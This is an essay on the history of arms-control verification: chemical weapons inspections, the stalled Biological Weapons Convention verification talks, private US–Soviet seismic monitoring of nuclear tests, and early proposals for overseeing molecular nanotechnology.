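The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical companies. These inspections are the closer parallel to monitoring biology or AI, because the chemical industry is private, huge and mostly harmless.

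The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Those in Schedule 1, such as sarin, have almost no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which plastics manufacturers use in bulk. Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it through their governments. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for four days. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give five days' notice and may stay for one day. They compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

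Chemical companies helped negotiators work out how inspectors could do this without exposing trade secrets. Under the resulting procedures, called "managed access", a host can cover equipment and can also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains chemicals relevant to the treaty. OPCW instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares the sample with a library of those chemicals and identifies nothing else. At a sensitive site, inspectors may agree to see only some rooms if they can pick them at random. If they choose 10 rooms out of 40, they have a 25% chance of entering the one room that hides illegal work, or a 44% chance of entering at least one if there are two such rooms. A host who refuses access to something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not being used to violate the treaty.

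The convention provides for challenge inspections to cover undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. However, the accused state can dispute the site's boundary, and inspectors may wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they get inside.

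No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, probably in large part because governments fear embarrassment. A government that requests one openly accuses another, perhaps on the basis of intelligence it would prefer to keep secret. Four and a half days may be enough to clean out a small laboratory, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to be vindicated. It can also demand an inspection in return. Defenders of the system argue that the threat of inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries it out, but it can't deter as much now as it may have in 1997, because every member has declined to use it for so long.

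States have preferred less hostile procedures. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples, and the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. This worked because Britain had the evidence and wanted inspectors to see it.

### Why biology is harder

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, summarises the central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention as a ban on biological agents and toxins of "types and quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification. So an inspector who finds a dangerous bacterium in a freezer still has to work out why it is there.

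Measuring quantities is not much help either. A single bacterium that divides every half hour can produce a billion descendants in 15 hours, so nobody could set a significant quantity for anthrax or find a diversion by subtracting one stock from another. A plant can also destroy its cultures quickly and go back to making vaccine. According to NTI, any nation with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, so inspectors would have a very large number of sites to visit.

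Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, argue that it would not be enough to watch a shorter list of only the laboratories with the strictest containment. A weapon could come from a laboratory with weaker containment, or from several small ones with desktop machines for making DNA. They also think lists of dangerous pathogens can create a false sense of security, since scientists can now alter seemingly harmless organisms to make them deadly.

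Under the treaty, a state that suspects a breach can only consult other states or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia. The UN sent two expert groups, but neither reached a firm conclusion. NTI concludes that investigators must arrive while the evidence is fresh and have full access to sites and victims. In 2022 Russia called a formal meeting over its claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. When the meeting failed to reach agreement, Russia complained to the Security Council, which voted down its proposal for an investigation.

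Members also exchange annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the declarations, and many states don't submit them. According to NTI, only 48 states, little more than a quarter of the membership, submitted declarations for 2016.

### The protocol that failed

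BWC members tried to add inspections in the 1990s. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that none would be sufficient alone but that some could be useful in combination. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 and went slowly. In the draft text issued by the negotiating body, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), square brackets mark wording that had not been agreed. They enclose the 60-day deadline for a state's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it and the word "verification".

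By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put together a complete compromise text. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-containment laboratories and some other facilities. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these, with managed access, and investigated suspected breaches. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the text even with changes.

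The United States argued that such visits would cost a lot and detect little, because illegal work looks like legal work and a careful cheat would keep it out of declared sites. It also argued that visits would risk exposing honest states' biodefence secrets and drug companies' strains and methods, and that passing an inspection would make a cheat look compliant.

Supporters, including most of America's European allies, argued that declarations give other states specific claims to check against intelligence, that the risk of discovery makes cheating less attractive, and that the chemical industry had learned to live with inspectors. They did not claim that the protocol would catch every cheat, and they complained that the text was weak partly because American negotiators had resisted stronger provisions for visits.

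The United States was probably right to worry that inspections would expose secrets, because false alarms would be common and an innocent laboratory might have to open its files to clear itself. The argument that cheats would move their work to sites inspectors don't visit is weaker, because it applied equally to nuclear inspections, and there governments responded to Iraq's cheating by giving inspectors wider access. There was a danger that a clean inspection would be taken as proof of innocence, but it would be smaller if inspectors carefully reported what they had not seen.

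In September 2001 American newspapers revealed that US government agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Officials described both projects as defensive. Critics saw them as another motive for the United States to refuse inspections, though the plant also supported the American argument that such facilities are easy to build and hard to notice.

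### The working group of 2023–2026

The United States reopened the subject twenty years later, in 2021, when it proposed a working group on measures that might "enhance assurance of compliance", as Guthrie (2022) reported for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of citizens' groups. The treaty's 2022 review conference created the group and gave it seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. The group can adopt its report only by consensus.

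Even if the BWC Working Group's proposals were adopted in full, they would not produce an inspectorate soon. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends setting up another working group to consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks, investigations and possibly a new organisation. That second group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. The draft would also raise the permanent staff of the treaty's support unit in Geneva from three to seven, partly by keeping a fourth post that was due to end in 2027.

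At the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates struggled to publicly reaffirm text they had accepted in private. Guthrie (2026) reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* that the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marked formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. On the first day, delegations objected to the first yellow paragraph. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. By the end of the week, green and yellow text made up 93.5% of the draft, including almost all the list of subjects that the future verification group might discuss.

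That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and states can abandon all of them if they can't agree on the whole. The remaining disputes are also among the oldest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, which some states see as a barrier to peaceful science and others as a sovereign right. Delegates also disagree about how far the new bodies should have to work by consensus. According to an automatic UN transcript of the last meeting, Russia wanted a whole paragraph about the planned science body kept in brackets over this issue.

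The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it must report to the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates he was optimistic but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates were already asking whether to work through a different treaty, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

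Zakaria and Naik propose a way around the technical objections. They would combine declarations, health data, open sources and some site visits, and grade each state on a scale instead of ruling it compliant or not. This would distinguish governments that lack the money to regulate their laboratories, which would get help, from those that are cheating. The approach seems sensible for the great majority of states, but a middling grade would be a poor basis for confronting a suspected violator, since the Security Council would want to know whether the state had broken the treaty. Others hope that artificial intelligence could help detect weapons programmes, but Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe such ideas as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious.

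### Where states still refuse

Members of the IAEA and the OPCW are legally required to fund the organizations, admit their staff and answer their questions, whereas a private monitor has to ask for money, access and information. A government can turn away a private team, such as the seismologists who went to a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, without breaking any promise. A state that shuts out treaty inspectors usually violates its treaty obligations, and other governments can act on the refusal without waiting for proof of what it was hiding.

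North Korea was the first serious test of this after Iraq. In 1992 the IAEA found that the country's plutonium samples did not match its account of how much it had produced. American satellite photographs pointed to two sites where North Korea might have hidden the waste, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and the board reported the refusal to the Security Council within weeks. Up to that point, every step had worked as the designers intended. But the Council had no remedy its members were willing to use, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

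Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten significant quantities. In November, they still had not been able to check where the uranium was.

Some states never gave inspectors full access. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which of their civilian sites to offer for safeguards. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (Jiji Press, 2026) notes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026.

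Governments can also oppose the investigators themselves. In 2017 a joint UN and OPCW team concluded that Syria's government had used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The following year OPCW members, none of which has a veto there, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The UN secretary-general has a separate power to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked him to review how it works, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

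## 1986–1997: private seismologists at nuclear test sites

In July 1986, American seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group better known for lawsuits against the US government, set up instruments in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had agreed to let them in, though no treaty required it.

In 1986, underground nuclear tests were still legal. A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left out underground ones because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons (kt), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, though both governments said they were observing it. Many people wanted a complete ban, and American officials who opposed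 one often argued that nobody could verify it.

### The agreement of May 1986

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had been trying to count secret US tests. In *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (Hughes 2026), he said that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could have detected the small ones, but that nobody would have paid for a project aimed only at the American side. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries. Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but dropped the idea after a young Soviet diplomat who saw the drafts insisted on adding a call for Reagan to join the moratorium.

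*An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev, told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel in October 1985 that foreigners might be allowed to put seismometers around the main Soviet test site. The two men organised a workshop in Moscow the following May. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) made its proposal there on 22 May 1986, and six days later it signed an agreement with the Academy to set up and jointly staff stations near the main Soviet and US test sites.

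NRDC had a month to start. Cochran (1987) recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for the equipment in just over a week. The first station began operating on 9 July.

On the same day, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party (1986) passed a resolution supporting the agreement. It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered publicity, including an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. Velikhov remembered a less orderly process, telling Spencer in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* that a Politburo meeting had called for more study when the Americans and their equipment were already in Kazakhstan. The defence ministry thought the stations were too close to the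 test site, and others wanted equal access in America. Gorbachev made no final decision but left him free to continue. Both accounts could be right if the meeting took place a few days before the resolution, though Velikhov was speaking eleven years later. In either case, access depended on a few Soviet leaders, who could have withdrawn it.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

By the end of August 1986 the joint teams had stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, about 200 km from the test site near Semipalatinsk. They first used surface seismometers and battery-powered digital recorders, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Pairs of American seismologists took turns running the stations with colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth.

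Scripps also ordered better equipment for more than $600,000. Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less surface noise, and the teams lowered high-frequency seismometers into them. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million, which made this NRDC's largest project yet.

High frequencies mattered because a country might cheat by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. In the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic verification, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimated that full decoupling could reduce a signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies, but probably by a factor of only 7 to 10 at high ones. A station that recorded high frequencies well would therefore have a better chance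 of detecting a muffled test.

Experts disagreed about the lowest test limit that could be reliably monitored. Charles Archambeau, who directed NRDC's seismic research, had argued with two co-authors that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit. Cochran said the first Kazakh data were consistent with their assumptions. OTA found that expert estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kt, and that seismologists disagreed about how far results from one part of Kazakhstan would apply to the rest of the country. Data from three stations on quiet granite could hardly settle these disagreements, and Archambeau had a stake in his own published estimate.

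In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site. According to Cochran's 1989 paper on the project, they wanted to test the stations' sensitivity, see how well high-frequency waves travelled in the region, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes. OTA reproduced the record of a 0.01 kt chemical explosion (equivalent to 10 tonnes of TNT). A station 255 km away recorded it clearly, although waves from a big earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

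### From magnitude to yield

Monitoring the 150-kt limit was a different problem, because nobody could miss an explosion that large. The difficulty was measuring it. Seismologists began with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives first. Its magnitude is

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. Analysts averaged the results from many stations and converted the average magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula based on explosions whose yields they knew:

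m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The US government kept its values of a and b secret, but they came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Under Kazakhstan it is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger magnitude there. If the difference is Δ, the magnitude of a Kazakh explosion is a + Δ + b log₁₀(Y). An analyst who leaves out Δ and solves the Nevada formula will get

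estimated yield = Y × 10^(Δ/b)

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a Δ of 0.35 for the Kazakh site. Because of the secrecy, b has to be assumed, but 0.75 is reasonable. The multiplier is then 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a lawful 150 kt explosion looks like one of about 440 kt.

American officials had good reason to know about this error. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kt device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the deep rock is also cold. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave it a yield of 300 kt. With b at 0.75, that implies a Δ of about 0.43.

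Adding stations would reduce only the random error in magnitude. If that error is 0.15 at each station, averaging 25 independent stations cuts it to 0.03, or about 10% in yield. The bias of 0.35 would remain, because every station records waves that left through the same cold rock.

Analysts could use the Kazakh stations to measure the bias. A P wave loses the same amount of energy between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recording Nevada tests in Kazakhstan would therefore show how much the route weakened a wave, and analysts could then correct their readings of Soviet tests. They could also compare how strongly distant earthquakes registered in the two places, though Cochran thought this would be less accurate.

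### The accusation of cheating

In 1976, when the two countries began to observe the 150-kt limit, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for Kazakhstan. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

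With the same illustrative values, half a correction leaves a bias of 0.175, which multiplies yield estimates by about 1.7. A 150-kt test is then estimated at 257 kt, and any test above about 88 kt looks like a violation. Correcting by half was cautious if the only worry was missing a violation, but it made false accusations much more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims to a failure to allow for geology.

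Officials also exaggerated how much the random error would help a cheat. They gave the uncertainty as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of readings would fall between half and twice the true yield, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kt might have been 300 kt. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kt test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or less. Even a 200-kt test would have measured that low only about 21% of the time. Assuming independent errors, three such tests in a row would have done so less than 1% of the time, too rarely for the Soviet Union to have planned a weapons programme around it.

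A yield estimate slightly above the 150 kt limit proved little, since about half of all tests at exactly the limit would give one. OTA found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimates above the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests also had estimates above it when analysts treated them the same way. OTA concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

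The NRDC project played only a supporting part in this. Cochran reported in 1987 that a preliminary analysis of its data was consistent with Soviet compliance, but there was already a good deal of other evidence against the accusation, including comparisons of P waves with waves that travel along the surface and avoid the hot rock. Government panels of seismologists had for years been asking for a larger correction.

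### Switched off in Kazakhstan, kept out of Nevada

The Soviet Union conducted no tests during the project's first seven months. When testing resumed on 26 February 1987, the Soviet government insisted that the stations shut down around each explosion. A military official flew to every station a few days before each test to seal the instruments and returned the day after it. The American team then had to travel to each station to restart it, and by April the stations had been off for about half the time. A participant quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) had expected that the stations would be allowed to stay on during tests.

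Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little scientific damage if restarting became quicker, because the project was meant to show that stations could detect unannounced tests. NRDC was also now getting advance notice of Soviet tests, which nobody outside had received before. He was right about the project's purpose, but stations that the host can switch off offer little protection against cheating. Anyone planning a secret test could have announced another one as a reason to seal the instruments. However, seismic stations abroad could also detect explosions at the Kazakh site. In July 1985 an array in Norway had clearly recorded a 0.25-kt explosion there from 3,800 km away.

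NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists in September 1986 to help choose sites for instruments around the Nevada Test Site. The State Department would let them visit the proposed sites only if they first went to the test site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way of measuring yields. In CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. The Soviet government refused because it saw the demonstration as part of an attempt to renegotiate the 1974 treaty. The seismologists got seven-day visas and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. An American team installed temporary instruments at the sites in February 1987 without the Soviet seismologists.

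Soviet reluctance may also have contributed. A spokesman for the Academy had said in July 1986 that Soviet scientists were unlikely to go to Nevada because his government did not want to appear to condone further testing. A visiting American official, surprised to hear of the restrictions, suggested that Velikhov write to Reagan, and Velikhov eventually got the scientists permission by doing so.

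NRDC described itself as an "honest broker" between the two governments. That was partly true, as it briefed American officials regularly and offered to hand the project over to them. But it also wanted a test ban, and the project's first aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to one. Sceptics could reasonably ask whether NRDC would have announced the opposite result. The best answer was that other seismologists could analyse the data themselves.

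### What the project changed

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, Representative Edward Markey held up its first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which voted that day to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. House and Senate negotiators removed the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Von Hippel and colleagues link the vote to the 1992 law that restricted American testing and to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, go further and credit the project with breaking the deadlock in negotiations.

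These judgments come partly from people connected with the project. Von Hippel and Cochran helped create it, and Amramina and Pilipenko work at the institute that ran its Soviet side. Other causes were probably more important for the test ban. Gorbachev had stopped testing and offered to accept verification before any American arrived. In 1989 radioactive leaks from two Soviet tests set off a popular movement in Kazakhstan that helped close the site. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason for new warheads. The idea of in-country stations also predated the project. The United States proposed one at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979 but backed out after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

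In 1988, as part of their own verification programme, the US and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with CORRTEX cables and seismology. The cables at the Nevada explosion reportedly gave 155 to 163 kt, apparently a violation by the United States, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant seismometers had given 140 kt. American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit and the difference was well within the method's error. For the Soviet explosion, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives 113 kt, calculated from seismic data. The US government kept the official results secret, even though NRDC said Moscow had no objection to releasing them. The secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge which method was better.

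CORRTEX was useless against secret tests, because someone has to install the cable before the explosion. Van der Vink and Paine, who worked for a seismological consortium and for NRDC, argue that this was partly why it appealed to opponents of a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, gave their argument some support when he wrote in 1988 that time spent on such techniques would make demands for a ban easier to resist.

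The project's influence is clearest in its stations. In 1988, under a second agreement, NRDC and the Academy began moving the three Kazakh stations elsewhere in the Soviet Union and adding two more. That April, the US Geological Survey and a consortium of American universities called IRIS took over the American side with government money. The White House had rejected a similar network a year earlier. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told the Senate that the new stations would stay switched on during all Soviet tests. The 1990 rules for verifying the 150-kt limit named three Soviet stations for American use, and two of them, Arti and Obninsk, had opened under NRDC's second agreement. The private project probably got official monitoring started sooner than governments would have managed alone, but its effect on the test ban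 seems to have been modest.

### The Kara Sea event of 1997

Seismologists, unlike nuclear safeguards inspectors, can learn a good deal without entering the country they are monitoring. On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a small shock, of magnitude about 3.5, near the Russian test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the CTBT the year before, and American intelligence had noticed activity at the site. Later that month, American officials told reporters that the shock had looked like an explosion and that they suspected a nuclear test. The suspicion came at a bad time for the treaty's supporters, because President Clinton was about to ask the Senate to approve it.

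University seismologists could check the claim because many of the recordings were available to them. They concluded that the shock had come from beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University also compared its waves with those of an earlier nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. The August shock had strong shear waves, which an earthquake produces along with compression waves as blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion produces mainly compression waves because it pushes outwards on the surrounding rock. Norwegian seismologists then found that a smaller shock had followed from the same area about four hours later. The two shocks fitted an earthquake and its aftershock much better than a bomb.

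None of these scientists needed Moscow's permission, just as analysts who watch AI data centres by satellite do not need the owners' permission. Governments paid for most of the instruments the seismologists relied on, including the main stations in Norway and much of the IRIS network. They were still independent, because they could obtain the recordings and publish a conclusion that embarrassed American officials.

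In November 1997 a panel of outside experts advising the CIA agreed that the shock was not a nuclear test and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at Novaya Zemlya. The panel would not say for certain that the shock was an earthquake.

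## 1986–2015: plans to watch nanotechnology before it arrived

Seismologists could compare the Kara Sea shock with a known nuclear test, but people who planned to monitor molecular manufacturing had no example to study, because the technology did not exist and still does not. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", programmable machines much smaller than a living cell, which would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where the designer wanted. Cells already do something similar when they build proteins. With the right instructions and materials, an assembler could also build another assembler.

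### Why the warning had to come early

In *Nanosystems* (1992) Drexler described something more like a factory, in which fixed molecular machines make tiny parts and larger machines join them together. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that reviewed the subject in 2015, lists his estimates of its performance. The factory would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, and a production system could double its own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds too. If each doubling takes a time T, growing from a mass m of machinery to a mass M takes

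t = T × log₂(M/m)

If the doubling time T is 10,000 seconds, one kilogram of machinery becomes 1,000 tonnes after 20 doublings, or a little over two days. Shortages of power, raw material and space would probably slow a real factory a great deal. But even at a tenth of the speed, it would reach 1,000 tonnes in 23 days, which is less than the month nuclear inspectors allow themselves to detect a loss of separated plutonium.

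Nuclear inspectors can also track a rare material, whereas molecular factories would use common elements, mainly carbon, and might fit on a desk. A monitor that waited for the first factory to appear could have very little time to act and nothing distinctive to look for, so most of the proposals focused on the years before then.

The best-known fear was "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes the living world. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately. He and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, worried more about large numbers of cheap weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products.

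### Developers who score themselves

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found in 1986, wanted developers to monitor themselves. It drew up guidelines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and in 2004 turned them into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. The company scorecard had eight items, including encrypting instructions, keeping audit trails and avoiding self-copying machines. If a company did build such machines, they were supposed to depend on something not found in nature, such as an exotic fuel, and a copying error was supposed to destroy their instructions so that they could not evolve.

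The institute said precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage. A company that built self-copying machines and left them able to evolve would lose ten points, but could still score 30 out of 40 if it did everything else well. Nobody outside the company would check its answers. The government scorecard was more demanding. Under it, organisations would have to be open to third-party inspection to use advanced forms of the technology, and those that certified their compliance would get cheaper insurance.

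The Foresight Institute cited NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines as a precedent, pointing out that privately funded researchers had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. Unlike NIH, however, the institute had no grants to withhold. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made the guidelines hard for organisations to accept. He hoped that later versions could lead to laboratory certificates, random inspections and legal penalties.

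### Giving the technology up, or opening it to inspection

In *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant stopping the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics altogether. Drexler had suggested protecting the biosphere with a shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system, but Joy thought the shield might itself attack living things. He wanted verification like that for biological weapons, and expected scientists to report violations by their colleagues.

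The Register (2000) thought Joy's verification proposal was impractical but liked his idea of new intellectual property protections, which might have made companies more willing to let inspectors in. Joy had modeled the verification on inspections for biological weapons, but the talks on those inspections collapsed fifteen months later.

In 2002, Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, sketched two treaties in the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*. The first would adapt the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to permit peaceful nanotechnology. States would report their work to the United Nations and the public, and open all their facilities to one another's representatives on reasonable notice. The second would ban nanotechnology and create an Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology, which could carry out challenge inspections and refer offenders to the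 Security Council.

Howard offered these only to start a debate, and he saw many of the difficulties himself. The inspection clause he borrowed was meant for a few stations on the Moon, whereas nanotechnology would involve a vast number of laboratories and firms. He left the method of verification to an annex that he did not write. The ban also needed a definition that inspectors could apply. As Jacobstein points out, most of chemistry would count as nanotechnology if size were the only test. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had not ratified a definition of nanotechnology after three years of work.

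Opponents of a ban doubted that it would make anyone safer. Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. The Foresight Institute argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This assumes that the 0.01% could succeed alone. Howard thought that terrorists could get such weapons only by stealing or diverting what a large, well-funded field had already developed. If so, a ban on the field would hold them back too. He was probably right about the early stages, when the basic science is missing, but his argument would be much weaker once somebody had published a working design.

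### Control built into the factory

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002, proposed building the controls into the machines. A single international programme would develop the first factory and then distribute tamper-resistant copies, which would make only products that a central administration had approved. The administration would therefore not need to search for forbidden goods.

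In theory, this solves the coverage problem for authorised factories. It works only if the international programme finishes first and nobody builds an unrestricted factory later. A flaw in the lock would exist in every copy. The administrators would also have a say over a large part of the world's manufacturing, and it is unclear who could have granted them that authority or revoked it if they abused it.

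### One body for many technologies

Other proposals did not depend on Drexler being right, because they covered several technologies. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada that also objected to self-governance by biologists, proposed an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. A United Nations body would track and assess new technologies before they spread, with public participation. It would consider effects on jobs and poor countries as well as safety. This broader scope answers the complaint that experts leave out social questions, as they did at Asilomar in 1975, but it would also give states much more to disagree about.

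The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, has programmes called NanoShield, BioShield, AIShield and SecurityPreserver. The last comes closest to monitoring, and the foundation describes it as a search for ways to warn of attacks before anyone has fully designed them. This is an aim more than a method, since the description doesn't specify which signs to look for or who would respond to a warning.

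Grant Wilson set out a much more detailed plan in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group. His proposed treaty would cover nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. An international body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil-society representatives would decide when there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. States would then have to restrict it, and its developers might have to rebut the concern before continuing. The most dangerous laboratories would register internationally, give notice of planned work and open their records to inspectors. Citizens could take disputes to a special court, and a majority or two-thirds of the member states could overrule the body.

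Wilson distrusted scientists who assess their own risks, such as the physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, who had judged the safety of their own collider. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk, but he wanted a single treaty because the three fields were likely to merge and because states could add other technologies to it without new negotiations. He conceded that states would hardly accept widespread regulation of "entirely speculative" risks. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests a worse problem, since governments that would not accept inspections for biology alone had little reason to accept them for all three fields.

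Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an organisation that could host such a treaty. More than 3,500 non-governmental organisations had consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, but only states could propose treaty text there. The World Health Organization had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco, and had little money. They leaned towards a new body, perhaps modelled on the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private groups and which drafted the treaty on trade in endangered species. They warned that many governments were tired of new treaties, and that it might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe to change their minds.

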